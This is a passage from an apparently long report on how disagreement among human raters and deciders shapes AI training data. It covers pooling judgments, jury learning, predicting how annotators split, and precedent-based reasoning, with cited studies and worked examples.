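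Coyne recommends separate rating systems for separate qualities, so that experts could judge medical accuracy and a representative group could judge political neutrality. The developer would still have to decide how much weight each quality gets when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this and responds that designers, evidence and a representative group have the same three roles in that decision, so someone has to choose which of them should settle the tradeoff.

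### Asking for opinions or asking people to apply a rule

Instructions can remove much of the disagreement among raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups and asked them to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
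| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed rules | 94% | 0.78 |

Giving people a short definition did not help. They disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their own opinions, so they were probably relying on their own views too.

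The detailed rules replaced 20 people's views with those of whoever wrote the rules, without bringing anyone's values closer to anyone else's. Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right. A company that wants to enforce its own policy needs raters who apply that policy, and can treat disagreement as a sign of mistakes or unclear rules. A researcher who wants to know what people consider hateful should ask for opinions and keep the disagreement.

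High agreement can also come from a bad rule. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe researchers who defined violence on television so precisely that their raters agreed closely, but the definition put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a violent crime series. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement is noise when people count words or measure a video's length, but is informative when they must draw on their own beliefs, as when identifying sexist language. They warn that even then, some disagreement comes from fatigue or confusing instructions.

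### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can keep every rater but trust some more than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate how reliable each rater is, infer the true preference behind the noisy ratings, and give more weight to comparisons on which people agree. They report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks.

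Weighting raters by how often they match the consensus makes sense if a true preference exists and raters miss it at random. If raters disagree about values, this can treat a minority as careless workers. Suppose someone agrees with the majority on 100 easy comparisons and disagrees on 100 others, always because they think the model should refuse. They match the majority half the time, the same as someone who tosses a coin. Both would get the same weight, although the first rater has a clear and predictable position.

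Checking whether raters give the same answer twice would distinguish these two people. But giving contested comparisons less weight would still weaken training on difficult tradeoffs, and the model may then rely on whatever it learned elsewhere.

### Learning values that are robust to inconsistency

Some people respond that AI should learn an account of human values that holds up despite people's inconsistency and disagreement. A capable enough model might predict what a committee would decide after careful discussion, so the committee would not have to meet.

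The usual answer is that checking the predictions requires at least some real human decisions. These decisions could be much better than quick ratings. People from different backgrounds could deliberate, with AI pointing out contradictions in what they say, and then review how the model would apply their principles to particular cases. The checks would also have to continue, because values change and a model might behave differently once it is in use.

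Anyone who builds such a model must also decide which inconsistencies to correct. The person who gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0 would probably admit a mistake on seeing the scores side by side. The person who gave the answer about Kanye West 87 and 54 might stand by both scores, explaining that the answer was balanced but evasive. Developers could show raters their conflicting scores and ask them to choose. If people still split 60/40 on whether a model should answer a dangerous question, developers would have to decide what the model should do even if they could predict that split perfectly.

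## Pooling the decisions of many people

If ten people decide the same case, a developer can combine their answers by taking the mean, counting votes or fitting a statistical model. Pooling can cancel errors that people make independently, which is how a chess program came to play better than anyone whose games it learned from.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

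Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty. The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, a model picks moves at random in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, while near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

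Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1. With unlimited data, log-loss training gives the model the average of its teachers' probabilities. If R₁ to Rₖ are the average rewards that k teachers earn, and each teacher is equally likely to supply any decision, then

model's reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest of R₁ to Rₖ

Lowering the temperature removes this limit. Suppose only one move is good in some position. Player A finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder X. Player B also finds it 40% of the time but otherwise makes blunder Y. Averaging the two players' choices gives 40% for the good move and 30% for each blunder, so the good move is now the most likely.

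The usual way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. The model then plays the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 47% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, it plays the good move every time, although both players usually blunder. (The proof uses a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

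If each teacher always made the same choice in a given position, the most likely move would be the one with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe low temperature as a majority vote. They prove that a model beats its best teacher at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always taking the most popular option would beat that teacher. The most popular option can still be bad. If A and B both favoured blunder X, the model would play X every time at a low temperature.

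Voting removes blunders in the same way that it removed the answers of the 40 surgeons who would not operate. In chess this does little harm, because the result of the game shows whether a move was bad. A vote on a value tradeoff discards the minority's answer without any evidence that it was wrong.

### Why diversity mattered

Across 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. In some positions, the gain was more than 5 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vote mostly helped in a few critical positions, where weak players tend to blunder in different ways.

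They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. Stronger players would then share more of their weaknesses, so a vote would cancel fewer of their mistakes. As evidence, they measured how much the moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the set that went up to 1500.

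This comparison uses three sets of games and mostly covers openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely repeat. Another explanation is also possible, since all the models that improved stopped at about 1500, which may be as well as a small model can play without seeing the board.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of independent errors more directly. They created a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of it and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

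Such ignorant experts could produce a good model only because their true beliefs agreed, while their false beliefs were scattered over many wrong answers. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so everyone who errs gives the same answer. If 11 people err independently, their majority is right 75% of the time when each person is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

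Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. A model can still do better than the people it learns from if they mostly write about what they know, since a lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to discuss the law. Many of the decisions in this report were not matched to expertise in this way. When courts assign bail cases almost at random, judges who predict flight risk poorly get as many cases as those who predict it well. The model of New York's judges may have benefited because their random errors cancelled out, but not because judges chose the cases they understood best.

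### The limit of averaging

When deciders estimate an amount, a formula shows how much shared error restricts the benefit of pooling. Suppose n deciders estimate the same quantity. Each has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two deciders have a correlation of r. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

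variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

For ten deciders with a correlation of 0.3, this is

s²(0.3 + 0.7/10) = 0.37s²

If their errors were independent, it would be 0.1s². The table applies the formula to claims adjusters whose individual estimates have a standard deviation of $10,000 around the right figure.

| Number of adjusters | Typical error of the mean, independent errors | Typical error of the mean, correlation of 0.3 |
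|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $3,200 | $6,100 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $5,500 |
| Unlimited | $0 | $5,500 |

The floor of $5,500 comes from the part of the error that the adjusters share. If a medical report understates an injury, everyone who reads it will estimate too little. Another report may lead everyone to estimate too much. These errors might balance out over many claims, but on any one claim they act as a bias, and the adjusters' agreement makes the wrong figure look reliable. If the adjusters also have a constant bias b, such as a habit of underestimating every claim, the mean squared error of their average is

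b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding more adjusters reduces only the last part, (1 − r)s²/n. Finding people who make different mistakes, perhaps because they have different training or information, often helps more. If five deciders have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their mean is 0.28s². With a correlation of 0.3, the variance stays above 0.3s² no matter how many equally accurate deciders are averaged.

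Measuring r requires knowing the right answers, so nobody can estimate the floor for criminal sentences.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Voting can also produce a result that makes no sense, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a site's rule is to remove a post if the threat is credible and the target identifiable. Three moderators consider a post:

| | Is the threat credible? | Is the target identifiable? | Remove the post? |
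|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finn | Yes | No | No |
| Gita | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every moderator has applied the rule correctly. The majority finds that both conditions hold but rejects the removal that the rule requires. The answers may depend on values as well as facts, because the moderators have to decide how likely violence must be before a threat counts as credible.

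What a model learns from these moderators depends on how the developer collects their answers. If the developer records only the final decisions, the majority label is to keep the post. If the developer trains a model on the majority label for each condition and then applies the rule, the result is to remove the post. A model trained on all three majority labels learns to label both conditions as met but still keep the post. The Borda count has a similar problem, since the winning answer can depend on which other answers the developer happened to show.

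Adding moderators can make a contradiction more likely. If 60% of a large group accept each condition, and a person's answer to one is unrelated to their answer to the other, only 36% will accept both. The group will then almost certainly vote by majority to accept each condition but reject removal.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. All three reject the idea, but for different reasons. One thinks the danger isn't serious, another that the device won't work, and the third that the cost is too high. Yet a majority of two accepts that the danger is serious, a different two that the device works, and another two that the cost is bearable.

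They prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group must decide on two independent claims, on whether both are true, and on whether it is false that both are true. No method of combining individual answers can always give a complete and logically consistent set of group answers while meeting three conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individually consistent views.
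- It treats all people equally.
- It treats all claims alike, so that the group's answer on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, in the same way for every claim.

The proof is short for three people. Under the last two conditions, whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on how many people accept it. In the moderators' case, two accept that the threat is credible, two accept that the target is identifiable, and two accept that these are not both true. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three claims, which can't all be true. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects all three. To be complete, it must then accept that the threat is credible and the target is identifiable, which contradicts its rejection of the first two claims.

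A group has to give something up to escape this result. List and Pettit show that majority voting is consistent when an odd number of people can be ordered in a line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Moderators who differ only in strictness can be ordered this way, and the one in the middle is always in the majority, so level noise alone causes no contradiction. Eve, Finn and Gita can't be ordered this way because Finn and Gita are each stricter than the other about a different condition, as in pattern noise.

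The group could also vote only on the conditions and let the rule determine the outcome. In this example, that would remove a post that two of the three moderators want to keep. The moderators would also have to agree on which questions come first, because someone who is sure that the post should stay up may take this as evidence that the threat isn't credible. Another solution is to give one person the final say, but then the moderators are no longer treated equally.

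Requiring a larger majority prevents contradictions but leaves some questions undecided. With three questions, more than two-thirds of the moderators must agree on each answer. The three moderators would then have to be unanimous, and they would settle nothing about this post.

### Predicting how people divide

A developer can train a model to predict how people will split instead of forcing it to give one answer. The prediction has to include which side has the majority as well as how much people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that a model that predicts 80% approval when the real figure is 20% gets the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority wrong.

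Another approach is to predict each person's answer and add up the predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that tested both approaches on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. Overall, the three systems that best predicted the split of answers all started from predictions of individuals' answers.

Predicting individual raters' answers is still hard. On the irony data, which had 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. A rater's past answers helped large language models much more than age, gender or other demographics, though some smaller models benefited from knowing a rater's nationality or ethnicity. All the raters in the test were also in the training data,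 so the competition doesn't show how well the systems would predict new raters' answers. None of the tasks was mainly about a tradeoff between values.

Later training can make a model worse at representing how people's decisions are split. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that training models to follow instructions made them worse at matching target distributions. The paper's alternative training method matched or improved on the original models in 20 of 21 comparisons.

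Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied what happens to the losing side in everyday dilemmas where people from different cultures might reasonably choose differently, such as whether to put individual freedom or the group first. They trained models to favour one side and tested them on new questions. The models soon chose that side nearly every time. With further training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. On most of the questions where they failed to do this, they also failed a test of recognizing which answer belonged to which side.

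A little extra training in recognizing both sides' answers reversed the damage in one model, raising its success at following either side from near zero to over 90% while largely preserving its trained default. Most of the training data in these experiments favoured one side on every question. Keeping only the majority's choice, as a consensus label for intensive-care patients does, can make a real dataset just as one-sided.

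Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to train for high reward while keeping several views in use. The developer sets a target share for each view and penalizes the model for departing from it. In theory, the best solution gives each view a share proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the penalty. If ordinary training turned the surgeons' 60/40 split into 98/2, a target of 60/40 would give about 90/10 with α at 0.5, and 68/32 with α at 0.9. The method leaves the relative frequency of answers within each view unchanged.

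In practice, they measure the shares across all the relevant questions, not for each question. A model could therefore meet a 60/40 target by always taking one side on some topics and the other side on the rest. They argue that this is more natural than making a model vary its answer to the same question. Their preliminary test covered only two settings, but the model moved closer to the target in both. The developer still has to choose the target.

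### Choosing whose votes count

Jury learning makes that choice explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a comment. A developer then specifies the makeup of an imaginary 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The median of those averages is the verdict.

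Their data contained 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. A standard model that gave one prediction per comment missed individual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. A model that also used each rater's demographic groups missed by 0.81, and the full model, which modeled each rater individually as well, missed by 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from modeling people's individual habits. The standard model was also much less accurate for Black raters (an average error of 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), whereas the full model was about equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62).

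Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the choices of 16. Non-White people supplied about a quarter of the original ratings but filled about three-quarters of the seats on these juries. Many moderators said they wanted either equal representation or more seats for the groups that the sample comments targeted.

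On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37% on the others. However, the jury system predicted people's ratings better than the standard model, so some verdicts may have changed because the system was more accurate rather than because of who sat on the jury. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the original raters, using the same system for both, would separate the two effects.

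A jury pools votes, so the limit on averaging applies to it too. The method tolerates errors in predicting a few jurors' votes, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective against errors that affect most of the jury. One model predicts all 12 votes, so an error in how it interprets a slang term may skew them all in the same direction.

The developer could also abuse its power over the jury. A platform could leave out the people a policy affects most, or blame an unpopular decision on the jury. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people test how other juries would decide. Two developers might still choose different juries for similar sites, so the same comment could stay up on one and come down on the other, but users could see why from the published information.

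The method has since become more practical. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a system that matches or outperforms jury learning across several datasets, including for raters it hasn't seen. It was clearly better on data about the safety of AI conversations and trains about twice as fast.

### Acting once on a divided answer

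A system that predicts people would split 60/40 on whether to remove a post still has to keep it or remove it. Choosing at random, with odds that match the split, would give the minority its way in 40% of such cases, but two users who wrote the same thing could receive opposite decisions. Always following the majority treats those users alike, but people who are in the minority every time never get their way.

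The best action can depend on what a split between people means. Suppose 40 of 100 moderators think a threat is real, and this share is a fair estimate of the chance that it is. Suppose everyone agrees that leaving up a real threat is ten times as bad as removing an empty one. The expected harm of keeping the post is 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the expected harm of removing it is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The system should remove the post even though most moderators think the threat is empty.

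But suppose all 100 moderators agree on the chance of violence, and 40 want the post removed because they care less about free speech. The 40% is then the share of moderators who hold that view, not a probability, so multiplying it by the severity of a harm would be a mistake. The calculation needs a weight for free speech, which is what the moderators disagree about. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs to ask moderators separately how likely they think violence is and how much risk they would accept.

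Sometimes the system can avoid a final decision. It could hide the post temporarily and send it to a person, for instance whenever the predicted minority exceeds 30%. An assistant advising one user can often ask what that user values. Neither solution works if the decision is urgent and affects people who want opposite things.

For cases that need a single binding decision, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends preserving the disagreement in the reasoning. Courts do this when they rule by majority vote and publish dissenting opinions. A dissent doesn't change the ruling, but its argument remains available to anyone who has to decide a similar case.

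## Deciding new cases by precedent

Under precedent, anyone who faces a case similar to an earlier one must follow the earlier decision or point to a relevant difference. One person's decision can therefore apply to many cases, whereas pooling combines several people's decisions on one case. If people follow precedent reliably, each decision settles some future cases, so later decisions should agree more and be easier for a model to learn. Unlike the federal sentencing guidelines, the rule develops from decided cases, so nobody has to write it in advance.

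Suppose counsellors must decide whether to break a client's confidence to protect someone else, and cases differ only in the risk that the client will attack that person. One counsellor keeps silent when the risk is 10%. Later counsellors must then keep silent at any risk of 10% or less, because the argument for disclosure is no stronger. Another counsellor discloses at 20%, so later ones must disclose at 20% or more. Even counsellors who would have drawn the line at 5% or 50% must follow these precedents, so only risks between 10% and 20% remain open.

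### How an early decision becomes fixed

The final rule depends on who decides first. Suppose 60% of counsellors would disclose at a risk of 10% and 40% would not. If a randomly chosen counsellor decides the first such case, there is a 40% chance that the minority's view will bind everyone who decides later. A majority vote among 25 randomly chosen counsellors would adopt that view only about 15% of the time. Later decisions would be equally consistent under either rule, so a model could easily learn one that most counsellors opposed.

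In the result model of precedent, a past decision forces the same outcome in any new case that is at least as strong for that outcome in every relevant respect. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) prove that adding more cases never removes this constraint. The proof takes one step, because the precedent is still there after the other cases are added. A mistaken precedent therefore keeps forcing its outcome even if later decisions contradict it.

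Courts therefore need other ways to cancel precedents. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds dates and the hierarchy of courts to a formal model. In that model, a decision doesn't bind later courts if a court has overruled it or if the judge overlooked binding law. An AI developer would need the same information, or the AI would learn from the overruled decision as well as the one that replaced it.

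### The reason model

Most real cases have several considerations on each side. The philosopher John Horty developed the reason model to define exactly what a precedent then requires. As Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) explain in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, a court's decision must be consistent with how earlier decisions balanced the reasons. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, gives these definitions:

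- A factor is a relevant fact that favours one side.
- A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side.
- A rule, written U → s, means that reason U justifies a decision for side s unless something outweighs it.
- A case consists of the facts X, the rule that the decider applied, and the outcome.

Suppose the decider chose side s because of reason U. For any reason W on the losing side and any reason V on the winning side, the case sets the priority

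W < V

whenever the facts X include all of W, and V includes all of U.

For example, Hal tells a counsellor about a plan to attack a neighbour. Two factors favour silence: the counsellor promised confidentiality, and Hal will probably abandon treatment if the counsellor breaks that promise. One factor favours disclosure, the serious risk to the neighbour. The counsellor discloses because of the risk, which sets the priority

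{promise, treatment} < {risk}

The risk must also outweigh either of those factors on its own, and so must any larger reason that includes the risk.

Ines poses the same kind of risk, but the potential victim is a child, and the only reason for silence is a promise. Ines's counsellor has to disclose the risk, because keeping silent would rank the promise above it, which contradicts the decision in Hal's case.

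Precedent doesn't settle Jo's case. The facts match Hal's, except that Jo has agreed to a safety plan and moved in with relatives in another city. Nobody has yet weighed a safety plan against the risk, so the counsellor can keep silent because of the plan or disclose because of the risk. But the counsellor can't keep silent because of the promise alone, since the promise already ranks below the risk.

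The five factors in these cases can occur in 32 combinations. Hal's case settles the 8 that include the risk and no reason for silence other than the promise and the treatment. Jo's case would raise the total to 16, half of all combinations, whether the counsellor discloses because of the risk or keeps silent because of the plan.

Which new cases a precedent binds depends on the stated reason. Suppose Hal had threatened a child and the counsellor had still cited only the risk. Under the reason model, the decision would also bind cases with adult victims, but under the result model it would not, because the argument for disclosure is weaker without a child. Van Woerkom and colleagues use the result model because it fits ordinary training examples, which record an outcome but usually no reason. A label without a reason can therefore settle fewer cases than a label with one.

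### When precedents contradict each other

Suppose another counsellor, unaware of Hal's case, faces the same three factors with a client called Kim and keeps silent because of the promise. That decision ranks the promise above the risk, the opposite of Hal's case. The original reason model assumes that past cases are consistent and allows only decisions that keep them so. Once two cases conflict, no new decision can restore consistency, so applying the rule literally would forbid any future decision.

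Canavotto develops a suggestion of Horty's that deciders should only have to avoid adding new contradictions. The table shows what this allows.

| New case | Allowed after Hal's case | Allowed after Hal's and Kim's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ines: risk and child against promise | Disclose | Disclose |
| Same factors as Hal and Kim | Disclose | Either |
| Jo: risk against promise, treatment and safety plan | Either | Keep silent |

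Canavotto proves that the model forbids a decision exactly when the decision has a defeater and no supporter. A defeater is a precedent for the other side whose reason is also present in the new case, and whose facts included the proposed reason for the new decision. A supporter is a precedent for the same side whose reason is part or all of the proposed reason, and whose facts included every opposing factor in the new case.

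If Jo's counsellor wants to disclose because of the risk, Kim's case is a defeater. Hal's case is not a supporter, because Hal had no safety plan. The counsellor must therefore keep silent. This is intuitive, because the argument for silence is stronger than in Kim's case, which was decided in favour of silence. Likewise, the argument for disclosure is stronger in Ines's case than in Hal's.

Canavotto also proves that at least one decision is always allowed, so deciders never face contradictory obligations. The result model does not guarantee this. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two conflicting precedents force opposite outcomes in the same new case.

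When both outcomes are allowed, Canavotto suggests preferring the decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. If three counsellors had disclosed on Hal's facts and only Kim's had kept silent, this rule would favour disclosure. The earlier counsellors would in effect be voting, so, as in pooling, a minority could lose without being wrong.

A developer could use the same test to look for contradictions in training data. Checking a decision takes at most 300 comparisons when there are 100 precedents on each side, whereas checking every pair of opposing reasons would take more than a million comparisons with just ten factors on each side. A contradiction is more likely to be occasion noise if the same person made the conflicting decisions.

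### Testing precedent with people and language models

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested precedent with 156 online workers on two tasks. In one, workers read about personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community that votes on who was in the wrong, and judged whether the writer was at fault. In the other, they decided whether a Reddit comment should stay up. Chen and Zhang chose 48 difficult cases for each task. Copying the most similar past decisions would have matched the community's decision in no more than half of them.

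Some workers saw the community's written rules, and others saw past cases with their outcomes, which a program had selected by comparing the texts. Those in the second group marked each past case as a precedent or as not applicable, and the most common outcome among their chosen precedents became their decision. Five workers judged each case under each method. Chen and Zhang also had a language model, GPT-3.5, use both methods. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the community's decision.

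| | Written rules | Binding precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conflicts: people's accuracy | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Personal conflicts: agreement between people (kappa) | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Personal conflicts: language model's accuracy | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Moderation: people's accuracy | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderation: agreement between people (kappa) | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Moderation: language model's accuracy | 70.8% | 93.8% |

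The rise in people's accuracy was statistically significant for moderation but not for personal conflicts. The language model may have done well partly because its training data included posts from these communities. Chen and Zhang did not measure whether precedents made the model's answers more consistent.

People agreed more about the decisions, but they did not agree about which past cases were precedents. Kappa for the choice of precedents was −0.04 for personal conflicts and −0.07 for moderation, slightly worse than chance.

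Some of the extra agreement may be automatic, because people judging the same case chose from the same list of past cases. Suppose a list contains six removals and three approvals. Someone who marks five at random will get a majority of removals 88% of the time, and two such people will reach the same decision 79% of the time. If other lists lean equally far towards approval, random marking will produce a kappa of 0.58, which is higher than the workers achieved. The workers' choices did carry some information, since the workers were right about 60% of the time on cases where copying similar decisions would have been right at most half the time.

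Workers also gave their own decisions after looking through the past cases. These decisions matched the community's only 53.7% of the time for personal conflicts and 47.9% for moderation, and were much less consistent with one another. Most of the improvement therefore came from binding people to the precedents they had chosen, rather than from showing them examples.

In a version published in 2025, Chen and Zhang tested 95 people from five groups but reported only accuracy. Members of three Reddit communities moderated comments, and two groups of online workers, one that had seen toxic posts online and one that had also been targets of them, rated how toxic posts were. For each new case, some people saw 15 past cases and the others saw written rules. In four of the five groups, precedents raised people's accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 21 to 33 points. In the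 fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, neither gain was statistically significant. The samples were small, and people in the r/Coronavirus group judged only 10 comments between them.

If someone finds no applicable precedent, this system copies the most similar past decision, so a person who thinks a case is new can't decide it on its merits. Accuracy here means agreement with a community's past decisions. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that norms change as communities gain members, so a system that accurately follows old decisions may no longer reflect current members' values.

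### Choosing precedents in advance

A developer can give the first decider less power by establishing precedents before real cases arrive. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this for AI. The researchers collected 33 questions that people might ask a chatbot about the law. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what should determine the chatbot's response. One question came from a company that sells data about the players of its mobile games. The experts thought it mattered whether any players were children, what kind of data the company collected, and whether its advertisers collected data too.

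GPT-4 then wrote variants of the questions that changed one such detail at a time. In the final step, members of the public rate the appropriateness and possible harm of several responses to each variant, ranging from a refusal to a specific answer. They can also edit the variants.

This spreads the first decision over many people, but someone still has to combine their ratings, which brings back the problems of pooling. Feng and colleagues also suggest that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't take a firm position on it. Leaving such cases out would probably remove some random answers, but it could also remove hard tradeoffs, as filtering out inconsistent raters could. Feng and colleagues propose this process but don't test whether it makes answers more consistent.

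### Measuring contradictions in real data

Van Woerkom and colleagues measured how often real data violate the result model. They used records of 5,873 people, originally published to examine COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that defendants will reoffend. They treated each record as a precedent whose outcome was whether the person reoffended within two years. Youth, more prior offences and a more serious charge, among other factors, counted towards reoffending. Only 8% of the records were consistent with all the others.

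A few unusual cases caused most of the contradictions. One 49-year-old woman had no earlier offences but reoffended. Used as a precedent, her case would require predicting that about 85% of the people in the data would reoffend. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, and his case would require predicting that 69% would not.

These outcomes are events, and one person's behaviour doesn't bind anyone else's. When van Woerkom and colleagues simplified the data and replaced the outcomes with predictions from a short rule about age and earlier offences, consistency rose to 100%. The original result is still a warning about human decisions, because one mistaken decision could do as much damage as one unusual person. If someone in Houston ticked "secured bond" by mistake for a defendant with an exceptionally strong case for release, strict precedent would force a secured bond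 for almost everyone else.

Missing information can also make decisions look contradictory. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) tested the COMPAS program's own risk scores for consistency. At most 14% were consistent, and often almost none were, although the program relies largely on fixed formulas. The researchers attribute this to facts that the program uses but the published data omit, such as drug problems. By contrast, 84% of the program's recommended supervision levels were consistent, and these depend mainly on risk scores that the data include.

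A low figure for human deciders could have the same cause. Neither study measured human decisions, although van Woerkom and colleagues suggest bail data for a future test. The method can also find faulty data. It revealed that one defendant's raw risk score of 0.11 had become 8 out of 10, while another's higher raw score of 0.14 had become only 7.

### What an earlier decision commits us to

People can accept the same precedent but disagree about what follows from it. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares this problem in AI with a long debate in legal theory. Judges draw on precedents and models on training data, and both need a way to choose when past decisions support more than one answer.

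The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should make new decisions consistent with old ones, and use general moral principles to choose when several answers are consistent. On this view, Hal's case might commit counsellors to the principle that preventing serious harm matters more than keeping a promise. They would then have to apply it to very different cases, such as a client hiding a dangerous fault in a factory. Caputo compares this approach with constitutional AI, which relies on broad written principles.

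In the 1990s Cass Sunstein, who later co-wrote *Noise*, defended a more modest approach, in which judges can reason by analogy from case to case and agree on outcomes without agreeing on a general theory. Two counsellors might both disclose in Hal's case, one to protect the neighbour and the other to stop Hal from doing something that would send him to prison. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and it lets people with different values settle a case together. Caputo compares it with case-based methods such as the one by Feng and colleagues.

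Counsellors who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on the next. Suppose Lee makes the same threat as Hal but is on parole, so any report will send Lee to prison. The counsellor who wanted to protect the neighbour would still disclose, but the one who wanted to keep Hal out of prison might not. A model trained only on their matching decisions about Hal could not learn that they might disagree about Lee.

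Caputo argues that rules and cases need each other. A rule against vehicles in a park needs examples to show what counts as a vehicle, and an example is useful only if people know which of its details mattered. Caputo therefore proposes tools in which AI drafts rules and illustrates them with cases, and people respond to both. The aim is for a model to learn which features matter across cases as well as which outcomes people chose. (Caputo has since begun working with the University of Washington researchers.)

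### Whether similarity is a neutral test

Precedent is meant to make decisions depend less on personal values. Deciders ask whether a new case resembles an old one, which Chen and Zhang regard as a more objective question than what should happen. But people's values can also affect which resemblances they think matter.

Suppose a client called Max drives to work drunk every morning. One counsellor considers this a serious risk to other people and discloses it, following Hal's case. Another thinks Hal's case was about deliberate violence and keeps silent. Both believe they are following precedent, but their disagreement about values now enters through how they compare Max's case with Hal's, instead of directly through the decision to disclose.

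The workers' failure to agree on precedents is only weak evidence for this objection. Some workers may have required a closer resemblance than others, and Chen and Zhang note that people had many separate choices to make for each case. Sunstein's later position supports the objection more strongly. According to Caputo, Sunstein came to agree with Dworkin that analogies need principles from outside the cases to establish which similarities are relevant.

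Letting a program choose the similar cases doesn't avoid the problem. Chen and Zhang warn that text comparison can select cases that share only superficial details, such as names or places. Statistical methods also involve choices, as Van Woerkom and colleagues show by ranking racial groups in the COMPAS data by their tendency to reoffend. A ranking based on correlation put white people lowest and Asian people slightly above the middle. A ranking based on the share of each group that reoffended put Asian people lowest, at 28%, and white people slightly above the middle, at 40%. If race were a factor, the choice of statistic would change which precedents bind which cases. Neither statistic can determine whether race should be a factor at all, because that is a question about values.

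Which side a factor favours can also depend on the other facts. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together may be a reason to go. A model that gives every factor a fixed direction will sometimes impose the wrong precedent.

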